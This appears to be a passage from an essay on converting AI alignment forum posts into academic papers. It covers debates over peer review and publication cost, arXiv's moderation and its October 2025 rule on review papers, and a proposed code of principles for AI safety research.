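One of Manheim's two objections was that publication is a public good. Most of the benefit goes to other people, so researchers who consider only the effects on themselves will publish too little. This is a sound argument against researchers who say a paper isn't worth it for them personally, but it is weaker against Byrnes, whose estimate was about the progress of the whole field.

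He also argued that review improves quality. Without it, he wrote, it is easy to believe you are making progress on work that reviewers would quickly dismiss as "duplicative of work you're unaware of" or badly thought out. He had to think more clearly when writing for review. His argument is hard to deny in general, but reviewers don't catch every gap, such as the missing citations in interpretability papers.

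The known time demands are smaller than Byrnes feared, at least for preprints. Issa Rice spent perhaps 20 hours writing a forum post on why people work on agent foundations, and 89 logged hours turning it into a paper. With Manheim's share, the post and paper together took about 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks. One such paper a year would take less than a tenth of a researcher's time. But the paper was a preprint on arXiv, so the total excludes the further work of getting a paper into a conference. It also doesn't account for the pressure to choose topics that suit conferences.

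Manheim, the strongest advocate of conversion in these threads, also said that writing more, drawing figures and adding citations had improved the paper and been worth the time. He thought the hours spent adjusting the margins and making the style more scholarly had not improved it.

Despite their disagreement, Manheim and Byrnes both thought that a preprint is sometimes a good compromise. Manheim suggested also sending it to a journal, reading the reviews, and only then deciding whether to finish the process.

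### What arXiv's moderators accept

A 2022 LessWrong post argued that alignment researchers should put many of their posts on arXiv. Papers there appear in Google Scholar and are easier to cite, and citations bring more readers. One commenter had prepared evidence summaries for government and industry, and had almost always excluded anything that indexes like Google Scholar didn't list. According to the post, submission could sometimes be as easy as making a PDF.

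Neel Nanda wrote a post on "grokking", in which a network memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly learns the general rule. He printed the post to a PDF and uploaded it to arXiv, but the moderators rejected it as a "Blog post", a type of content arXiv doesn't accept. He then submitted a version typeset in LaTeX, like an ordinary paper, and they rejected that too, without giving a reason. In January 2023 the work appeared on arXiv as a conventional paper with several co-authors, and ICLR published it that year.

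This is about the closest example on record of the same research written up in different forms. A full rewrite succeeded where typesetting alone didn't, but the rewrite also added new material and more authors, so we can't tell whether the prose made the difference.

Other people's experiences varied:

- Byrnes turned a series of posts on brain-like AGI into a PDF, and arXiv rejected it. He could only guess whether the problem was the single-column layout, the casual tone and funny pictures, or the odd mixture of subjects. He put it on another server.
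- Manheim had never had trouble, even without an affiliation, and even with a paper that he now considers "poorly researched garbage".
- A mathematician with 28 papers on arXiv said that submitting one usually took less than 15 minutes.
- One commenter believed that the moderators hate independent researchers. Manheim doubted it.

The most detailed advice was to submit only work that had taken at least 300 hours, use a standard conference format, and put conceptual or philosophical pieces in the Computers and Society section.

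The argument came up again in the comments on Krueger's post. One commenter said that arXiv's moderators clearly didn't want forum posts unless their authors had done a lot of extra work to meet the site's requirements. The 2022 post's author objected that the post had included a warning about this, and that some LessWrong posts already look like papers. The two were mostly talking about different posts. The few that resemble papers can be quick to submit, but submitting an ordinary forum essay means writing a different piece.

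### The rule of October 2025

On 31 October 2025 arXiv announced that its computer science section would no longer take review, survey or position papers that hadn't been published elsewhere, citing a flood of AI-generated reviews. arXiv said this wasn't technically a change of policy, but *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) treats it as one in practice.

They tested arXiv's reason for the rule by using an AI model to sort papers by title and abstract, and a statistical method to estimate how many were AI-generated. The estimated share was 21.4% for reviews and position papers and 14.0% for other computer science papers, so arXiv was right about the rates. But the rule doesn't apply to ordinary research papers, which are far more numerous. By a second method, they accounted for almost six times as many AI-generated papers as reviews did.

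It also affects some fields much more than others. Reviews and position papers made up 2.4% of the computer vision papers in their sample, 5.7% of those in machine learning and 49.2% of those in Computers and Society, the section that forum users had recommended for conceptual work.

The rule would have delayed Ngo's paper, which was on arXiv in 2022 and was read and revised there well before a conference accepted it as a position paper. An author with a similar argument now has to get it accepted first or use another server. This could be awkward for the planned *Alignment Journal*, which requires authors to post a preprint on arXiv or a similar server. If arXiv counts conceptual arguments as position papers, authors submitting them to the journal would have to use another server.

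Meanwhile, ordinary computer scientists now publish a little more like forum users. For *Everyone Else Does It* (2025), Zhou, Chen and colleagues interviewed 15 people, mostly academics, in AI and human-computer interaction. Nine described preprints as a norm of their community. Five posted all their papers as preprints, and two had never posted one. Several now post earlier than they used to, partly because conferences have dropped rules against it. Their reasons included fear that somebody else would publish first, the need to be noticed among so many papers, and frustration with peer review. One thought the present pace was worse than when a researcher could spend a year on a good problem.

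Fifteen volunteers can't show how common any of this is. But these academics accept speed and the lack of review as part of the job, so it's less likely that those two features alone put them off forums. Venue still matters to some. One participant's former adviser, who had a background in chemistry, saw little value in preprints.

### A code for safety research

In July 2026, Navaie, an academic at Lancaster University, proposed a different kind of conversion, based on a code of eight principles for AI safety research. Under the code, researchers should register their plans in advance, report failures, match each claim to its evidence, and get an independent team to try to break any major result. Assessors give a paper 0, 1 or 2 points on each principle. None of the principles is about tone, jargon or use of the first person.

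Navaie tried related measures on ten papers. Nine discussed their limitations properly, four reported worst cases or deliberate attacks, and none cited an independent check of its main claim. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers with such a check could be as high as 28%. Navaie did the coding alone, and a larger study with a second coder is under way. In a separate test on eight papers, assessors using the points system agreed well with one another.

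The ten papers covered training from human feedback, attacks and safety tests, mechanistic interpretability and robustness. None was a forum post, so the pilot can't show whether forum research is checked more or less often than academic research. Navaie does discuss forum writing as related work, including Alex Flint's 2021 essay on why even people with few other beliefs about AI should take its risks seriously, and Nora Ammann's LessWrong sequence on what counts as evidence in alignment. Navaie presents the code as turning Flint's call for caution into definite duties, and Ammann's ideas into rules that a journal or funder could enforce.

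Higher-stakes research has to meet more requirements. Researchers whose results will be used to justify releasing an AI system should follow all eight principles. Early conceptual work, which is mostly what the forums published, needs only labeled conjectures, declared conflicts of interest and a short list of uncertainties. A post with a careful epistemic status already includes some of these.
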